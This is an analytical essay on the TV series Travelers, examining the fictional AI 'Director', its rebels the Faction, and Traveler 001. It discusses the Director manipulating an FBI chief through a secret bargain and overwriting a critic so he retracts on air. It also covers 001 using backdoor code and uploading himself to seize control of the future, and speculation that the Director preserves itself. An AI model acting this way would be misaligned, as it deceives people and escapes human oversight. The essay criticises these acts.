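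Jenny believes overpopulation is the greatest threat to the twenty-first century. "The Director wasn't capable of seeing the natural solution," she says. She expects to die too and calls the deaths a great sacrifice. When Philip protests, she answers with Protocol 1, "The mission comes first," which she follows as strictly as any of the Director's agents.

One viewer on MetaFilter thought it made no sense for Jenny to explain all this to her enemies just after they had revived her from an overdose. Metawitches suspects that she took the pills to get into the team's headquarters, where she could spy on them and discourage them from looking for a cure. In "U235", Jenny herself says that she feels no guilt and took the pills because she didn't want to suffer through the virus, which keeps its victims alive for a long time so that they can infect others.

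### Three seconds of power

Grace wants to respond to the plague by getting the Director running again. She explains in "U235" that the Grand Plan was taking longer than first projected, so the Director had sent a team to the past to refine uranium for its reactor. If MacLaren's team leaves a few kilos where the Director will be built, the fuel will be there when the Director needs it. But Forbes reaches the refinery first, kills the travelers who work there and steals 2.4 kilos.

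The team then pretends to have a second plan. They talk in front of Jenny about taking plutonium from a nuclear warhead, and the Faction prepares to steal that too. In the order to the naval base, Philip has deliberately named a Mark 46 torpedo, which has a conventional warhead, instead of the nuclear Mark 45. The team takes the weapon to abandoned mines in Canada, on the site of the future shelters. Forbes and his men seize it and carry it down a tunnel, where Carly sets it off by remote control.

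Meanwhile, in another part of the mine, Trevor hides the device that matters. It contains a small power source and a beacon that will respond to the emergency signal the Director sends when it loses power. Centuries later, the Director's supporters find the device. It powers the Director for only three seconds, but in that time the Director reroutes power to itself, locks the Faction out of the reactor and designs a cure. It also overwrites Jenny and Forbes. The new traveler in Forbes's body warns the team that the Director doesn't have a T.E.L.L. for every remaining member of the Faction.

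Several viewers on MetaFilter couldn't follow how this worked. One pointed out that the team had lived without the Director for months, yet for the Director the interruption now seemed to have lasted only a moment. The episode doesn't resolve this, though it does make clear which side won.

### The historians and the archives

The surviving members of the Faction go after the record the Director depends on. In "Philip", they break into the historians' update and take prisoners who know the altered history. Philip encounters Kyle there, who, like Luca, was still working with Hall in "21C" but has since joined the Faction.

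Kyle sympathises with the Faction's goal and becomes more convinced when it uses his information to save somebody's life. A historian has good reason to find this attractive, because he knows about many deaths that Protocol 3 forbids him to prevent. Jenny had made a similar appeal to Philip in "U235", telling him that her people ignored the protocols and did what was right, as he had when he rescued Aleksander. Philip replied that saving a boy was very different from killing almost a third of the population. Kyle saw the Faction save a life and apparently found that easier to accept. MacLaren's team kills Kyle and Luca while rescuing the other historians.

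In "David" the Faction attacks the travelers' archives. MacLaren tells FBI agent Joanne Yates that the Faction has been destroying parts of the historical record since it arrived, to blind the Director. The travelers counter this with the archives, where microscopic machines write phone calls, videos and other data into unused parts of the DNA in stored blood. Travelers then transfuse the blood into people whose descendants will survive into the future, so the data reaches the Director through their family lines.

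The Faction puts nuclear bombs inside the archives. The first destroys the London archive, and another destroys the Shanghai archive exactly an hour later. According to Metawitches, MacLaren thinks the stolen uranium was enough for four or five bombs, and Trevor recognises a design that nobody was supposed to build for another 22 years. The attackers leave David for dead in the Seattle archive, but he disarms the bomb there by pulling out its core with his hands. The Faction responds by setting off the Moscow bomb early.

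These attacks make some sense as a way to disable the Director, which can't choose hosts or learn from its missions without records. But the bombs are in large cities, and MacLaren tells David that he has saved 50,000 people in Seattle alone. In "Protocol Omega", Russia and China blame the United States for the explosions on their territory and launch a nuclear strike. The Faction's attempt to free humanity from the Director helps start the kind of war that the travelers came to prevent.

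### How Traveler 001's aims differ

Traveler 001 can't have come from the Faction, because he was the first traveler and left the future before any traveler had changed anything. By the third season, though, he is easy to mistake for the Faction's leader. Donahue was already confused by the end of the second, when the characters sometimes talked about stopping the Faction although 001 was responsible for what was happening. Donahue asked how 001 could belong to a movement that didn't exist when 001 left the future.

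At first he wants to stay alive and protect his son, Taylor. He has reason to fear the Director, which killed his wife, Irene, and his business partner, Oliver, by using them as messengers, according to Metawitches. In "001" he offers MacLaren a truce and claims he will face the Director once Taylor is safe, though the team doesn't believe him (MetaFilter).

The Faction captures 001 in "Perrow", while he is in the body of his therapist. He agrees to support it and moves into a new host, using the machine Simon built for him. In "David", a traveler in the body of Jeff, Carly's former partner, confirms that the two sides are working together. Both want to be rid of the Director, but 001 has no objection to one mind ruling everybody else, which makes him a poor ally if the Faction's members meant what they said about people making their own decisions. He later uploads himself to the internet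 and gains control of the future.

### The claim that a machine has no right to rule

TV Tropes sums up the Faction's case in three claims: a machine has no business telling people what to do, the Grand Plan has failed, and human minds would find better solutions. The Faction itself says surprisingly little of this on screen. The line that best states its creed is "decisions should be made by people, not a machine". Metawitches' record of the dialogue attributes it to Ellis and the Travelers Wiki attributes it to Grace, neither of whom belongs to the Faction.

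The objection to rule by a machine is the hardest to answer, because it would apply even if the Director never made a mistake. MacLaren's generation inherited the Director's rule without a chance to choose it. The people of Shelter 41 have even less reason to accept that rule, since they don't believe in the plan that is supposed to justify it.

When Ellis describes the two camps, Marcy replies that this kind of division is what got humanity into trouble. MacLaren adds that the world they left was loyal to the Director. But thousands of people from Shelter 41 were dead in that world, and they may have been the most likely to object. Marcy's answer also doesn't establish that the Director has a right to rule, since any ruler could argue that disagreement is dangerous.

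A better defence of the Director is that the travelers agreed to serve. Bishop says he volunteered, and the team swears an oath to its mission. But agreeing to go on a mission doesn't mean agreeing that the Director should govern everyone who stays behind. The Faction is right on this point, though the Travelers Wiki notes that nobody knows what kind of government the Faction would set up instead.

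### The claim that the Grand Plan is failing

The Faction can cite people on the Director's own side as evidence that the plan is going badly. In "Donner", a new arrival tells Philip, who is no rebel, that the future is getting worse. Grace says that deflecting the asteroid had basically no effect, and she admits in "U235" that the plan is behind schedule. By the third season, viewers had begun to doubt the plan too. Den of Geek's *Travelers Season 3 Ending Explained* asks whether the Director had any hope of ever succeeding.

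The Director's defenders can reply that the plan isn't finished, and that the Faction is responsible for some of the damage. In "Donner", a worse future could simply mean one with a civil war in it. The Faction's own members also count against its claim that the plan is a failure. If a traveler mission saved Shelter 41, they are among thousands of people who are alive because of the plan.

The Director does eventually give up on this version of history, but only after the Faction has destroyed most of the archives, so it is difficult to say whether the plan would have failed without the Faction's interference.

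### The claim that human judgement would do better

The plague is the Faction's one large attempt to improve on the Director's plan, and it is badly thought out even by the Faction's own standards. Even if the problem is too many people using too few resources, killing 30% of them at random also kills doctors, farmers and heads of government. Metawitches argues that the power vacuum could lead to wars and that the survivors might have more children to replace those they lost. It adds that smaller families can shrink a population without mass murder. Jenny mentions none of these difficulties.

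Donahue accepted the logic of reducing the population but couldn't see how anything else the Faction did would help the future. The attempt to kill the future president in "21C" supports his view. If TV Tropes is right about that episode, the Director had noticed something the human planners missed, which was that she could now win her election.

The best evidence for human judgement comes from the Faction's opponents. In "U235" the Director is offline, and MacLaren's team has to manage without orders. They break protocol to share information with other teams, invent the trick with the torpedo and build the device that wins the war. Grace insists that the Faction "can't outsmart the Director", but for most of the episode people outsmart the Faction without the Director's help. They then put the Director back in charge, and in three seconds it designs a cure that the doctors hadn't been able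 to find. The episode is a good argument for people and the Director working together, which is closer to Grace's view than to the Faction's.

The Faction doesn't let most people judge for themselves. Philip and Derek had no chance to judge the formula, because the Faction drugged one and lied to the other. Jenny mocks the team for doing anything they think the Director tells them, yet her own mission depended on that obedience.

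When MacLaren and Marcy accuse the Faction of murdering innocent people for their bodies, she calls the loyalists opportunists for taking people just before they die. She sees no great difference in taking them earlier, because everyone in the twenty-first century is already dead in her time. The charge of opportunism is a serious criticism of the travelers, but her argument for taking people earlier would excuse killing anybody. It also undermines the Faction's own principle, since people whose lives don't count can hardly have a right to govern themselves.

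Nobody asked the two billion people whether they would die for the future, or told London that there was a bomb in the city. In the episode "David", the title character is dying of radiation from the Faction bomb he disarmed in Seattle. He imagines the team sitting in his apartment and asks why they never told people what was going to go wrong. The imagined MacLaren says that the twenty-first century made the mess and the travelers are trying to clean it up. "But it's our mess," David answers. "We should be the ones to fix it." He wants people to make their own decisions, which the Faction says it wants too.

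## What does the Director do to people who never agreed to its plan?

David makes his objection to an imaginary MacLaren, and the Director never has to answer it. Unlike the travelers, who volunteered, the people of the twenty-first century had no say in the plan, and most never learn it exists.

### The rule about hosts

The Director normally takes a host only when that person is about to die. Introducing its interviews with Wright and McCormack, TV Show Patrol gave the usual moral defence that the travelers arrive at the moment of death, so "they don't actually kill anyone". Replacing somebody who was about to die should also disturb history less than replacing somebody with decades left. Fandom's *New Time Travel Show 'Travelers' Season One Lands on Netflix* questions this, because the traveler goes on living the host's life.

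Evan Narcisse, a critic at the science-fiction site io9, enjoyed the show but was uneasy about its premise. In his review, republished by Gizmodo Australia, he points out that travelers push people out of their bodies before they are due to die. This is usually only half a minute early, but he calls it "still a violation of the natural order". He also reads the show's dark jokes about host bodies as a comment on how disposable everyone's life is to people with larger schemes. Narcisse had watched only five episodes, too few to learn that the Director is a machine, and his complaint would apply equally to a human planner.

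Losing the last half-minute of life matters less than losing the decades the host might have had. The knowledge that lets a traveler survive could also have saved the host. In the pilot, a warning about the overdose might have kept the original Philip alive. The Director can't argue that saving him would have changed history too much, because his body survives either way. It lets him die because it needs the body. The host's last seconds are also painful. VODzilla.co's *Why you should be watching Travelers on Netflix* notes that the pilot shows the takeovers as the hosts experience them, with a countdown and cries of pain.

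### Whether the Director has to follow it

Grace Day, the school counsellor, is the clearest victim of a broken rule. In "Marcy", Traveler 0027, a programmer, takes her body without the Director's approval, after Grace has escaped her recorded death. According to Microsoft's synopsis of "Traveler 0027", one charge at the programmer's trial is that she overwrote a person "not assigned to be her host". That charge would not have applied if the Director had assigned her the counsellor, but the counsellor would still have died. The Director later thanks the programmer and lets her keep the body.

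Congressman Bishop's case is better evidence of what the Director itself will do. In "Bishop", the Director's plan calls for a device that will keep him alive through the plane crash. The team revives him at the crash site, and the Director then has a traveler take over his body, even though he has outlived his recorded death.

The television host in "Yates" is a harder case. He stirs up his audience against the travelers, and an attack that follows kills a political candidate's wife. SciFi Stream's *Yates* describes him as trying to expose the traveler network, while MacLaren and his new FBI partner, Joanne Yates, have to protect him after a threat. In the original history, somebody murders him. This time, a traveler takes over his body before the murder and apologises on air for manipulating his followers.

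He had a recorded death, so the Director could claim to have kept to the rule. But two armed agents were there to prevent that death, and he might have lived. The overwrite also removed one of the Director's critics and used his face to retract what he had said. His viewers couldn't have known that he hadn't changed his mind.

Jeff, Carly's abusive former partner, also becomes a host in "Perrow," after he confronts the team with a gun and tells them he knows what they are. His replacement, Traveler 5416, later suggests that the Director took Jeff only because Carly stood her ground and made it a matter of kill or be killed. Metawitches points out that Traveler 5416 knows little about Jeff or the couple's history when he blames her.

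Sometimes the Director's own plan puts its hosts in danger. In "Helios 685", travelers take over the soldiers attacking the laser and finally their commander, Major Gleason. The site is about to blow up because the travelers are going to fire the laser. An enemy can also endanger someone to make them a host. In "Ilsa", Traveler 001 has Simon laid across a railway line and waits for the Director to send a traveler into him. According to Metawitches, 001 tells the new arrival that he couldn't bring himself to kill Simon but knew the Director "would have no such compunction".

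The Director's technology doesn't require it to wait for a death, since it can execute travelers such as 0029 by overwriting them. These executions show that it could overwrite any passer-by, but not that it would, because they replace travelers whose hosts are already gone. The Director follows its rule of waiting for a death when the rule suits the mission, and no one in the twenty-first century can enforce it.

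### The messengers

The children the Director uses as messengers normally come to no harm, but neither they nor their parents consent. Mike's Film Talk's *Travelers Episode 2 Protocol 6 Fitting Review* (2017) describes a girl scout who comes to MacLaren's house to sell cookies and delivers the Director's warning that his team will be punished if it breaks protocol again. In "21C", as MetaFilter recounts, four girls are chatting on a pavement when three of them freeze, leaving the fourth, future president Anna, standing among them as a carload of strange men pulls up.

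The Director uses Aleksander even more coldly. It has him speak both the order to abandon him to his kidnappers ("Aleksander") and the order that cancels his execution ("Protocol 3"). There is also some physical risk, since Marcy has to restart Naomi's heart.

For adult messengers, the Director mostly chooses people who are already dying, much as it does for hosts. In "Ilsa", doctors have told Yates that her mother is essentially brain-dead but will take some time to die. Her mother then opens her eyes, gives her a message for the head of the FBI and dies. Metawitches thinks it was kind to spare an old woman a lingering death, but admits that this is a matter of opinion. That defence would be stronger if the Director had acted for the mother's sake. Yates had come to be with her mother at the end, and the Director used that time to deliver a message. It apparently could have given Yates the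 same message in Teslia's laboratory, where the two had already talked.

The Director killed Traveler 001's wife, Irene, and his business partner, Oliver, by speaking through them. If the story is true, these are its worst killings of outsiders, because neither victim was dying and the Director couldn't use a recorded death as an excuse. Metawitches warns that viewers learn much of 001's history from 001, who may be lying.

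In the episode "David", the Director uses David in both of the ways it uses people, for labour and as a voice. As he lies dying after disarming the bomb, Marcy begs the Director to help him, but no medical team comes. According to TV Tropes, the Director ignores her while he dies in agony, then uses his last moment to announce Protocol Omega. It had treated its own people differently. After the shooting in "Grace", according to Metawitches, it sent a doctor with enough nanites to save both Grace and Trevor. The Director may have had no doctor to send by the time David was dying, or it may already have given up on his world, but it doesn't tell Marcy why no help came.

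### Kat's marriage

Kat MacLaren is in no danger when Traveler 3468 takes over the body of her husband, Grant, and nobody tells her that Grant is dead. Protocol 5 requires the traveler to resume Grant's life, and he takes this to include the marriage. In the episode "Protocol 5", Kat confronts him about lying to his FBI partner, and he seduces her. She can't consent to sleeping with the traveler because she thinks he is her husband and doesn't know that Traveler 3468 exists.

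The traveler also learns things about Kat that she never told him. In "Kathryn", while the medics are repairing his body, he experiences Grant's memories and learns that Kat badly wanted children and that Grant had refused because a miscarriage had nearly killed her. The traveler then conceives a child with her, and in "Update" the pregnancy almost kills her again.

Before that, Marcy wants the pregnancy ended because it breaks Protocol 4. In his Mind Matters review, *Travelers Portrays AI As A Benevolent God*, Adam Nieri quotes MacLaren telling her that this is Kat's decision, and Marcy replying, "Well, talk her out of it!" Nieri, who opposes abortion, finds the scene deeply disturbing. A reader who disagrees with him about abortion could still object that Kat would have decided without knowing who the father was or why his friends wanted the pregnancy ended.

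The team tampers with Kat's memory at least twice. After the plane crash, Marcy erases Kat's memory of that day and the day before, and arranges the house to look as though Kat had been drinking ("Kathryn"). In "001", MacLaren finally tells Kat on video who he is, and she slaps him. The travelers erase that memory too, and "Ilsa" shows Kat and David fighting the people who inject them with the memory drug. The drug erases only 24 hours, but 001 had held them for 31, so the travelers have to invent an explanation for what Kat and David still remember.

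Kat recognises the feeling of lost time. She imagines accusing MacLaren of drugging her, only for him to sigh and reach for another syringe. When he actually comes in, according to MetaFilter, she pretends to believe the cover story. In "Naomi" he falsely tells her that she chose to take the drug to help with trauma. In "David" she throws him out because he is no longer the man she met.

The Director is only partly responsible for this. It makes MacLaren keep his cover, but a divorce would have fitted that cover well enough, because Grant and his wife had been drifting apart. MacLaren stays because he loves her. The Director does help hide the truth by sending Traveler 5069 to remove the team's confessions from the historical record.

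The team treats other people close to it similarly. Philip tells his friend Ray that they won enough on bets to pay off Ray's debt to a loan shark, and Ray hugs him. Metawitches thinks this goes too far, because Ray had been angry with Philip and the lie changes his feelings as well as his memory. Marcy implants a communicator in David without asking him. He discovers it in the episode "David", when he hears her voice in his head and, according to Metawitches, assumes he is dying.

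In the finale, MacLaren sends his mind into Grant's younger body on the day Grant met Kat, and tells her to give her boyfriend at the time a second chance. This frees her from the marriage, but again he makes the choice for her. The original Grant also loses some seventeen years of life, since he wasn't due to die until 2018.

### The bargain in "Ilsa"

The Director begins dealing with Stevenson, the head of the FBI, long before he knows it exists. His daughter Claire is in hospital, dying of a rare cancer, when the Director speaks to him through her. "I will save her life," it says, and adds that a day of reckoning will come. The next morning she begins to improve. Stevenson thinks it is a miracle and tells nobody.

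By the episode "Ilsa", Stevenson is minutes away from a worldwide assault on the travelers, and one team in Serbia is already dead. Yates tells him what her mother said before she died, that the bargain he made that autumn morning was "not with his God, but with me". Metawitches and MetaFilter both record these words. Stevenson understands that the day has come and cancels the operation.

The bargain was hardly fair. Stevenson couldn't ask what he would owe in return or who would decide it, and no father in his position would have refused. The Director let him believe that God had healed his daughter until the truth became useful. It had also put the head of a police agency in its debt without anyone else there knowing. Stevenson may well have been right to cancel the assault, since doing so saved many lives that day, but he didn't make the decision freely.

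Protocol 3 allows exceptions that the Director orders, so the Director can't really break it, although Metawitches says it did by saving Claire. The Director can cure a child whenever that serves its plan, and it leaves other children in the same hospital to die. Metawitches also sees a sad symmetry in how the Director saves Stevenson's daughter to secure a favour and takes Yates's mother to collect it.

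Nieri objects to this scene for religious reasons. He has a master's degree in science and religion from Biola University, a Christian institution, and works for the Walter Bradley Center, which publishes Mind Matters and argues that human beings are exceptional. He takes the scene to mean that "AI is god and always has been", and that the gods people have believed in for millennia don't exist. He calls this worship and gives these episodes seven out of ten for dogmatism, though he thinks fans of time travel may enjoy the series.

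He is right that the Director takes God's place in Stevenson's life. But the line only credits the Director with one cure and leaves open whether God exists. The Director also wanted something in return for healing Claire, which a benevolent god presumably would not. It is fallible in the episode too, since it has put 5069 into a body with schizophrenia. Stevenson doesn't worship it. He says reports of the travelers' technology keep him awake at night, and he can only hope he made the right decision.

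### After the FBI finds out

In the third season, some of this becomes known, mainly to the FBI. The Director tells Yates that discovery was inevitable at this stage and that cooperation with the authorities is now "the optimal path". It doesn't tell her how travelers get their bodies. She learns that from Stevenson and his deputy, Oslin, who call it murder. They have a case against the Director, but their main example is a group of FBI agents whom its enemies, the Faction, overwrote in "Ave Machina".

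Yates also becomes the FBI's liaison with the travelers. For the first time, somebody from the present can question the missions, but she has no power over the Director. Metawitches hoped that working openly would let the Director slow down or stop taking hosts. But it keeps taking them, including the television presenter in the next episode. The partnership is also fragile. In "Protocol Omega", Yates pulls a gun on MacLaren.

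The public learns much less. News organisations don't take 001's story about time travelers seriously, and the new traveler in Vincent Ingram's body agrees to say he had stopped taking his medication. Sci-Fi TV Rewatch's *Episode 281 Travelers S03E02 Yates* (2018) observes that most people now put travelers in the same category as aliens. People who hear the truth therefore have good reason to dismiss it, and they still have no say in the Director's plan.

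In "Archive," the law has to deal with a host's past. MacLaren tells Yates that Andrew Graeme, the serial killer in FBI custody, is now a traveler, but Yates refuses to release him. One viewer on MetaFilter objected that if Yates believes in overwriting, she must also believe the traveler is innocent. The viewer is right, but a court could hardly acquit him without hearing about the travelers, and the victims' families would have to accept that the killer was gone.

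After the team breaks him out, Graeme goes to see Samantha, a physicist whose new engine will cause a burst of gamma rays in twenty years and kill 1.4 billion people within hours. He explains the danger and asks her not to publish. She agrees to persuade her colleague to stop the project. Yates lets Graeme have a last meal at a diner before he goes to prison for murders he didn't commit.

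## Does the Director's plan work?

Graeme's mission may have saved 1.4 billion people, and results like that could outweigh much of the harm the Director does to hosts and their families. But the Director's purpose is to save the future, and the reports that arrive from the future are nearly always bad.

### The asteroid

The plan faces its biggest test early, in "Helios 685". MacLaren tells his team, "Prevent Helios, and we prevent the beginning of the fall," and says that this calculation by the Director started the program. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Episode 6* (2016) explains that in the original history, the asteroid Helios hits the Atlantic in 18 months, and the wave wrecks most of the eastern seaboard of the United States. Shortages and wars follow, and the world never recovers. Astronomers won't detect the asteroid for another two months, when it will be too late to stop it.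 The travelers mount a laser on the roof of a laboratory, where they can power it with antimatter belonging to a physicist, Dr Delaney, but firing it will blow up the site.

Before they set out, Trevor leads the team in an oath to undo their ancestors' errors "at peril of our own birth".

The mission goes badly. The reinforcements, who have taken over the elderly members of a suicide cult, arrive late because border guards hold up their bus over an expired passport. Major Gleason's soldiers then attack the laboratory. The Director leaves Protocol 3 in force, so the travelers may not kill the soldiers, and their best sniper has to shoot at the ground. Gleason's men kill almost all of them. Bloom, the chief engineer, persuades MacLaren's team to leave with Delaney because she expects the Director to step in, but the soldiers shoot her before she can turn the key that fires the laser. The Director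 sends travelers into the soldiers one at a time, and Gleason shoots each new arrival. When he is the last soldier left, he tries to shoot himself but is out of bullets, and a traveler takes over his body and turns the key.

Metawitches considers the Director's decision to protect the soldiers at the cost of a busload of travelers one of the stupidest things in the series, because the whole program had been leading up to that moment and the soldiers were about to die in the explosion anyway. The complaint is fair, and the Director never explains the decision.

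MacLaren's team watches the explosion from a van several miles away. Delaney asks how they will know whether it worked. MacLaren isn't sure that it did, because he and the other travelers are still there. TV, eh?'s *The Travelers try to assimilate* (2016) mentions the same doubt, and Netflix's synopsis of the next episode also describes the team as unsure.

### Why agents in the past can't measure success

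Later events suggest that travelers don't disappear when the history they came from changes. According to a MetaFilter summary of the episode "Jacob", Boyd comes from the history in which Shelter 41 collapsed, while the traveler in Walt Forbes's body comes from the one in which it survived. The two meet at a crime scene, so saving the shelter didn't erase Boyd. MacLaren assumes that if he had changed history enough, he would never have been born and would disappear, but he couldn't learn anything about the asteroid from his own survival.

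The team celebrates with champagne at the start of "Protocol 5". According to Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Episode 7* (2017), Philip announces that 91,462,000 more people will live. He presumably gets the figure from the history he memorised, which would include how many people the asteroid killed but not how many of them will now die of something else. MacLaren worries that Russia and China will detect the antimatter explosion and start an arms race. TV Tropes lists an antimatter arms race and the asteroid as separate causes of the collapse, so the team may have provoked the arms race by stopping the asteroid. Metawitches remarks that the Director could have sent a child to tell them how things turned out, but at the end of the episode it sends them another mission.

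The asteroid does miss Earth. It was due in 2018, according to Den of Geek, and the third season takes place that year without an impact. But the travelers who arrive after the mission bring little good news. The first is Traveler 4024, who arrives in the bomber's body in "Donner". According to TV Tropes' *Recap / Travelers S 1 E 08 Donner*, 4024 reveals only that deflecting the asteroid didn't help much, which may be milder than a warning that things are getting worse.

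It is strange that 4024 knows even that. MacLaren remembers only the old future, while a traveler who left later grew up in the altered history and remembers no other. To compare the two, 4024 would have to rely on what someone else told him.

Only Traveler 001 remembers the future as it was before any traveler changed it. Metawitches points out that he can question new arrivals and compare their world with his own, and he seems to have done so. In "Protocol Omega", Marcy asks the traveler in Jeff's body whether the future has got any better, and he answers, "Nothing the Director's done has made one bit of difference." He is actually 001, who has taken over Jeff without the team noticing. He is better placed than anyone to know, but he hates the Director and wants Marcy to turn against it.

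MacLaren has no such motive, and he tells the head of the FBI much the same thing. He says humans are nearly extinct and the program hasn't improved their chances. He says the decline began when climate change became unstoppable. Mass migration and famine followed, then diseases released by melting ice, the fall of governments, wars over what was left and finally nuclear winter. He doesn't know why deflecting the asteroid, Helios, failed to prevent this. The most likely explanation is that the Director's first calculation was wrong, and that Helios was one of several causes rather than the start of the decline.

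A defender of the Director could say that without its missions there would be nobody left. Agents in the past can't test this, because they never see the world in which the missions didn't happen. Philip comes closest because he has visions of other timelines, but they mostly show domestic scenes. In the finale he sees David alive, telling a funny story at dinner, and MacLaren and Kat bathing a baby. He doesn't see what becomes of humanity in the 25th century.

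The travelers disagree about how bad their original future was. In the same episode, Carly tells MacLaren that they could have stayed there and lived normal lives, like her mother and sisters. He remembers domes with a failing reactor, a diet of yeast and recycled water, and people "barely clinging to life".

### The Director withdraws

The Director uses the dying David to deliver Protocol Omega, which ends its interventions. MacLaren can't tell the FBI whether the Director stopped because the future has been fixed or because it can't be. Nuclear bombs have just destroyed three cities, which suggests that it can't be, but the Director hasn't said why it stopped.

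Trevor takes the news calmly. He thinks the Director has probably abandoned millions of timelines, most of which included some version of the team. The man in Jeff's body replies, "Yeah, but I live in this one."

MacLaren wants to carry on. Boyd objects that inventing their own missions "would make us no different than the Faction", so MacLaren proposes finishing a mission they already have, finding 001. Boyd's comparison is too harsh. MacLaren's team had acted without orders in "U235", when it stopped a plague and revived the Director, and nobody mistook that for the Faction's work. But her objection shows how completely some travelers depend on orders to know they are on the right side.

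MacLaren also depends on the Director's messengers. Protocol Omega means there will be no more of them, but when a girl steps in front of his car and recites coordinates, he insists on going. Carly suspects a trap. At a marina, a man who claims to be Traveler 001 offers to surrender if the team explains Protocol Omega. They realize at once that he is lying and call Yates out of hiding.

### How 001 takes the future

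The real 001 has been among them since they rescued Jeff from the ruins of an old shopping mall. He visits Marcy with a box of tea and tells her that the Director killed his wife, just as it killed David. Marcy realises who he is and throws boiling water in his face, but his men overpower her and take her to Teslia's laboratory. They have already shot Teslia and drugged Grace, who has told them that Ellis's backdoor code is still in Marcy's brain.

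001 says that with the code he can disable the Director permanently, and the future will belong to humanity. Marcy says that he means the Faction, with himself in charge, and he doesn't deny it. He adds that the procedure will erase her memory of David's death. She pretends to agree, seizes a gun from one of the guards and kills him. Then she shoots herself in the head so that nobody can use the code.

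A Metawitches reader asked why Marcy shot herself instead of 001. The recapper replied that the whole Faction knew about the code and would have kept hunting her. Marcy had also come close to suicide earlier that day, so she may have had more than one reason.

After her death, 001 can no longer defeat the Director quickly, but he still has a slower way. He transfers his mind into Ilsa and from there to computers all over the world, where he can wait 431 years until the Director's time and then take over. People in 2018 see the effects immediately, because whoever controls the future can send minds back to the present. MacLaren is on a video call with the leaders of Russia and China, and is close to convincing them that the Faction planted the bombs, when other minds take over their bodies. The American president and cabinet are next. Russia and China soon launch missiles. MacLaren guesses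 that generals fired them under standing orders to launch if anyone overwrote their leaders.

The Faction wanted to free people from a machine, but, as Den of Geek notes, it has helped install a ruler just as dictatorial and artificial as the Director, in a future that still has a nuclear winter.

### MacLaren's message to the Director

Philip says that he now sees only one timeline, and that it will end unless one of them goes back to a time before 001 arrived. Trevor objects that nobody can go back further than the most recent traveler. Grace answers that this is true from 431 years away, but shorter jumps disturb space-time less, so from 2018 they can safely go back twenty years. Ilsa has the power to do it, and the Director downloaded the program for the jump into Ilsa during the night.

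They still need exact coordinates, so MacLaren gives the place and time his host met Kat, Whytecliff Park at three in the afternoon on 18 August 2001. Yates, who has been listening, is unimpressed by talk of hope and tells him that his people didn't stop the collapse of civilisation and, if anything, "sped it up."

After talking with Kat in the park in 2001, MacLaren gives an envelope marked "HELIOS" to Samantha, the physicist from "Archive", presumably so that she can warn other scientists about the asteroid. At 8:33 a.m. on 11 September, he sends an email from a computer in the World Trade Center, in the office where the Director meant 001 to arrive: "TRAVELER PROGRAM WILL FAIL. DO NOT SEND 001." Then the original Marcy, a nurse whom 001 has never injured, meets David on a bus. The final shot is of a computer display showing that version one of the program failed and version two has begun.

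In the email, MacLaren predicts that the program will fail and asks the Director not to send one particular man. He doesn't ask it to abort the program, so the Director isn't defying him when it tries again. Rowles (2018), in *'Travelers' Season 3 (and That Ending, Explained)*, overstates the email by paraphrasing it as an instruction to abort.

### What version two says about the Director

The most hopeful interpretation is that the Director learns from its mistakes. SciFi TV Rewatch's *Episode 289 Travelers S03E10 Protocol Omega* (2019) calls the new timeline another chance to save the human race. Rowles (2018), in *Let's Talk About Season 4 of Netflix's 'Travelers'*, imagines the Director restarting over and over until it has learned enough to succeed. The nine attempts in the episode "17 Minutes" are an earlier, smaller example of this trial and error.

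The Director learned from the failures at the lake because it had footage and later records to study. MacLaren's email is only eight words long. It has nothing about the Faction, Shelter 41, the plague or the archives, and it doesn't explain what was wrong with 001. If the Director knows only this much, it could easily repeat every other mistake. It will do better only if it can somehow see the abandoned timeline, or if MacLaren lives to tell it more.

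Some fans think all three seasons were a simulation. According to Den of Geek, they think the Director could have run version one in nanoseconds, before it sent anyone back. That would explain how it can start again despite the rule about earlier arrivals. But Grace has already explained MacLaren's jump without a simulation, and nothing else in the finale requires one.

A darker interpretation is that the Director discards people along with their timelines. It is unclear what happens to the world MacLaren leaves. Rowles believes that the email erases it completely, in which case its people are gone, and so is everything the travelers did for them. Metawitches describes abandoned timelines as left to fend for themselves. If so, billions of people are still there with missiles overhead and 001 in control of their future. David is alive again on the bus, but the woman he loved was Traveler 3569,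 and Den of Geek asks whether it is enough for him to be happy with a different Marcy. Rowles isn't sure which Marcy she is. He also complains that endless restarts would leave nothing at stake for viewers. The Director, too, has less reason to care how much harm any one attempt does if it can always start again.

The third possibility is that an agent the Director had abandoned rescued it. MacLaren had no orders, Philip thought of the jump, and the coordinates came from the MacLarens' marriage. Grace disagrees. She says the Director kept silent because it knew the team would think of this, and that it sent them what they needed. Metawitches agrees and argues that the Director often leaves the pieces of a puzzle for the team to put together.

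The program in Ilsa is good evidence for Grace's view. The Director couldn't reach 2001 from its own time, so it needed somebody in 2018 to make the shorter jump. It seems less likely to have foreseen everything else. Trevor thought 001 was inside Ilsa and was about to smash it with a pipe when the others arrived and stopped him. Grace had also expected the Director to stop 001 from taking the code and then from uploading himself, but it did neither. The Director probably prepared a means of escape and left the rest to people who no longer had any duty to help it.

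What's on Netflix wonders whether the Director is secretly preserving itself, since if its program succeeds, nobody might ever need to build it. The site admits that this is speculation. The Helios mission counts against the theory, because the Director ordered it and it was supposed to prevent the ruined future the Director came from.

The show was cancelled before any episode revealed whether version two does better, or whom the Director sends in place of 001. What's on Netflix points out that the Faction shouldn't exist at first, but a new mission could save Shelter 41 again. MacLaren has less than 15 minutes to leave the tower, and the scene ends as he turns towards the door. If he survives, he may one day meet another Traveler 3468. Den of Geek expects climate change and other causes to ruin the planet even if Samantha's colleagues deflect the asteroid.

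## Is it reasonable to trust a planner whose reasons cannot be checked?

Travelers in the second program will presumably face the same choice as those in the first, who received orders without explanations and had to decide whether to obey. Most of them did obey, and they had a reason. Trevor comes closest to giving it in "Protocol 3", when he suggests that the Director is balancing more possibilities than any human could understand. As an argument, the agents' position is roughly this:

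1. The Director knows far more than I do about what my actions will lead to.
2. The Director wants what I want, which is to save humanity.
3. So I will do more to save humanity by obeying the Director than by following my own judgement.

This argument is stronger than it may look, because the Director only has to make fewer or less serious mistakes than the agent would. Agents also become worse judges the longer they stay, because the history they learned goes out of date. But the conclusion follows only if the order comes from the Director. An agent therefore has to trust the Director's competence, its aims and the channel that carries its orders, and good evidence about one of these may be irrelevant to the others.

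Joseph Raz's theory of authority, Annette Baier's account of trust and an old dispute about secret morality help to test the argument. None of these philosophers was writing about *Travelers*, so the applications to the Director are this report's own.

### When an authority deserves obedience

The legal philosopher Raz wanted to know how anyone can have a duty to submit to another person's will. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he revises and defends his answer, the service conception of authority, which holds that an authority is legitimate because of what it does for the people under it.

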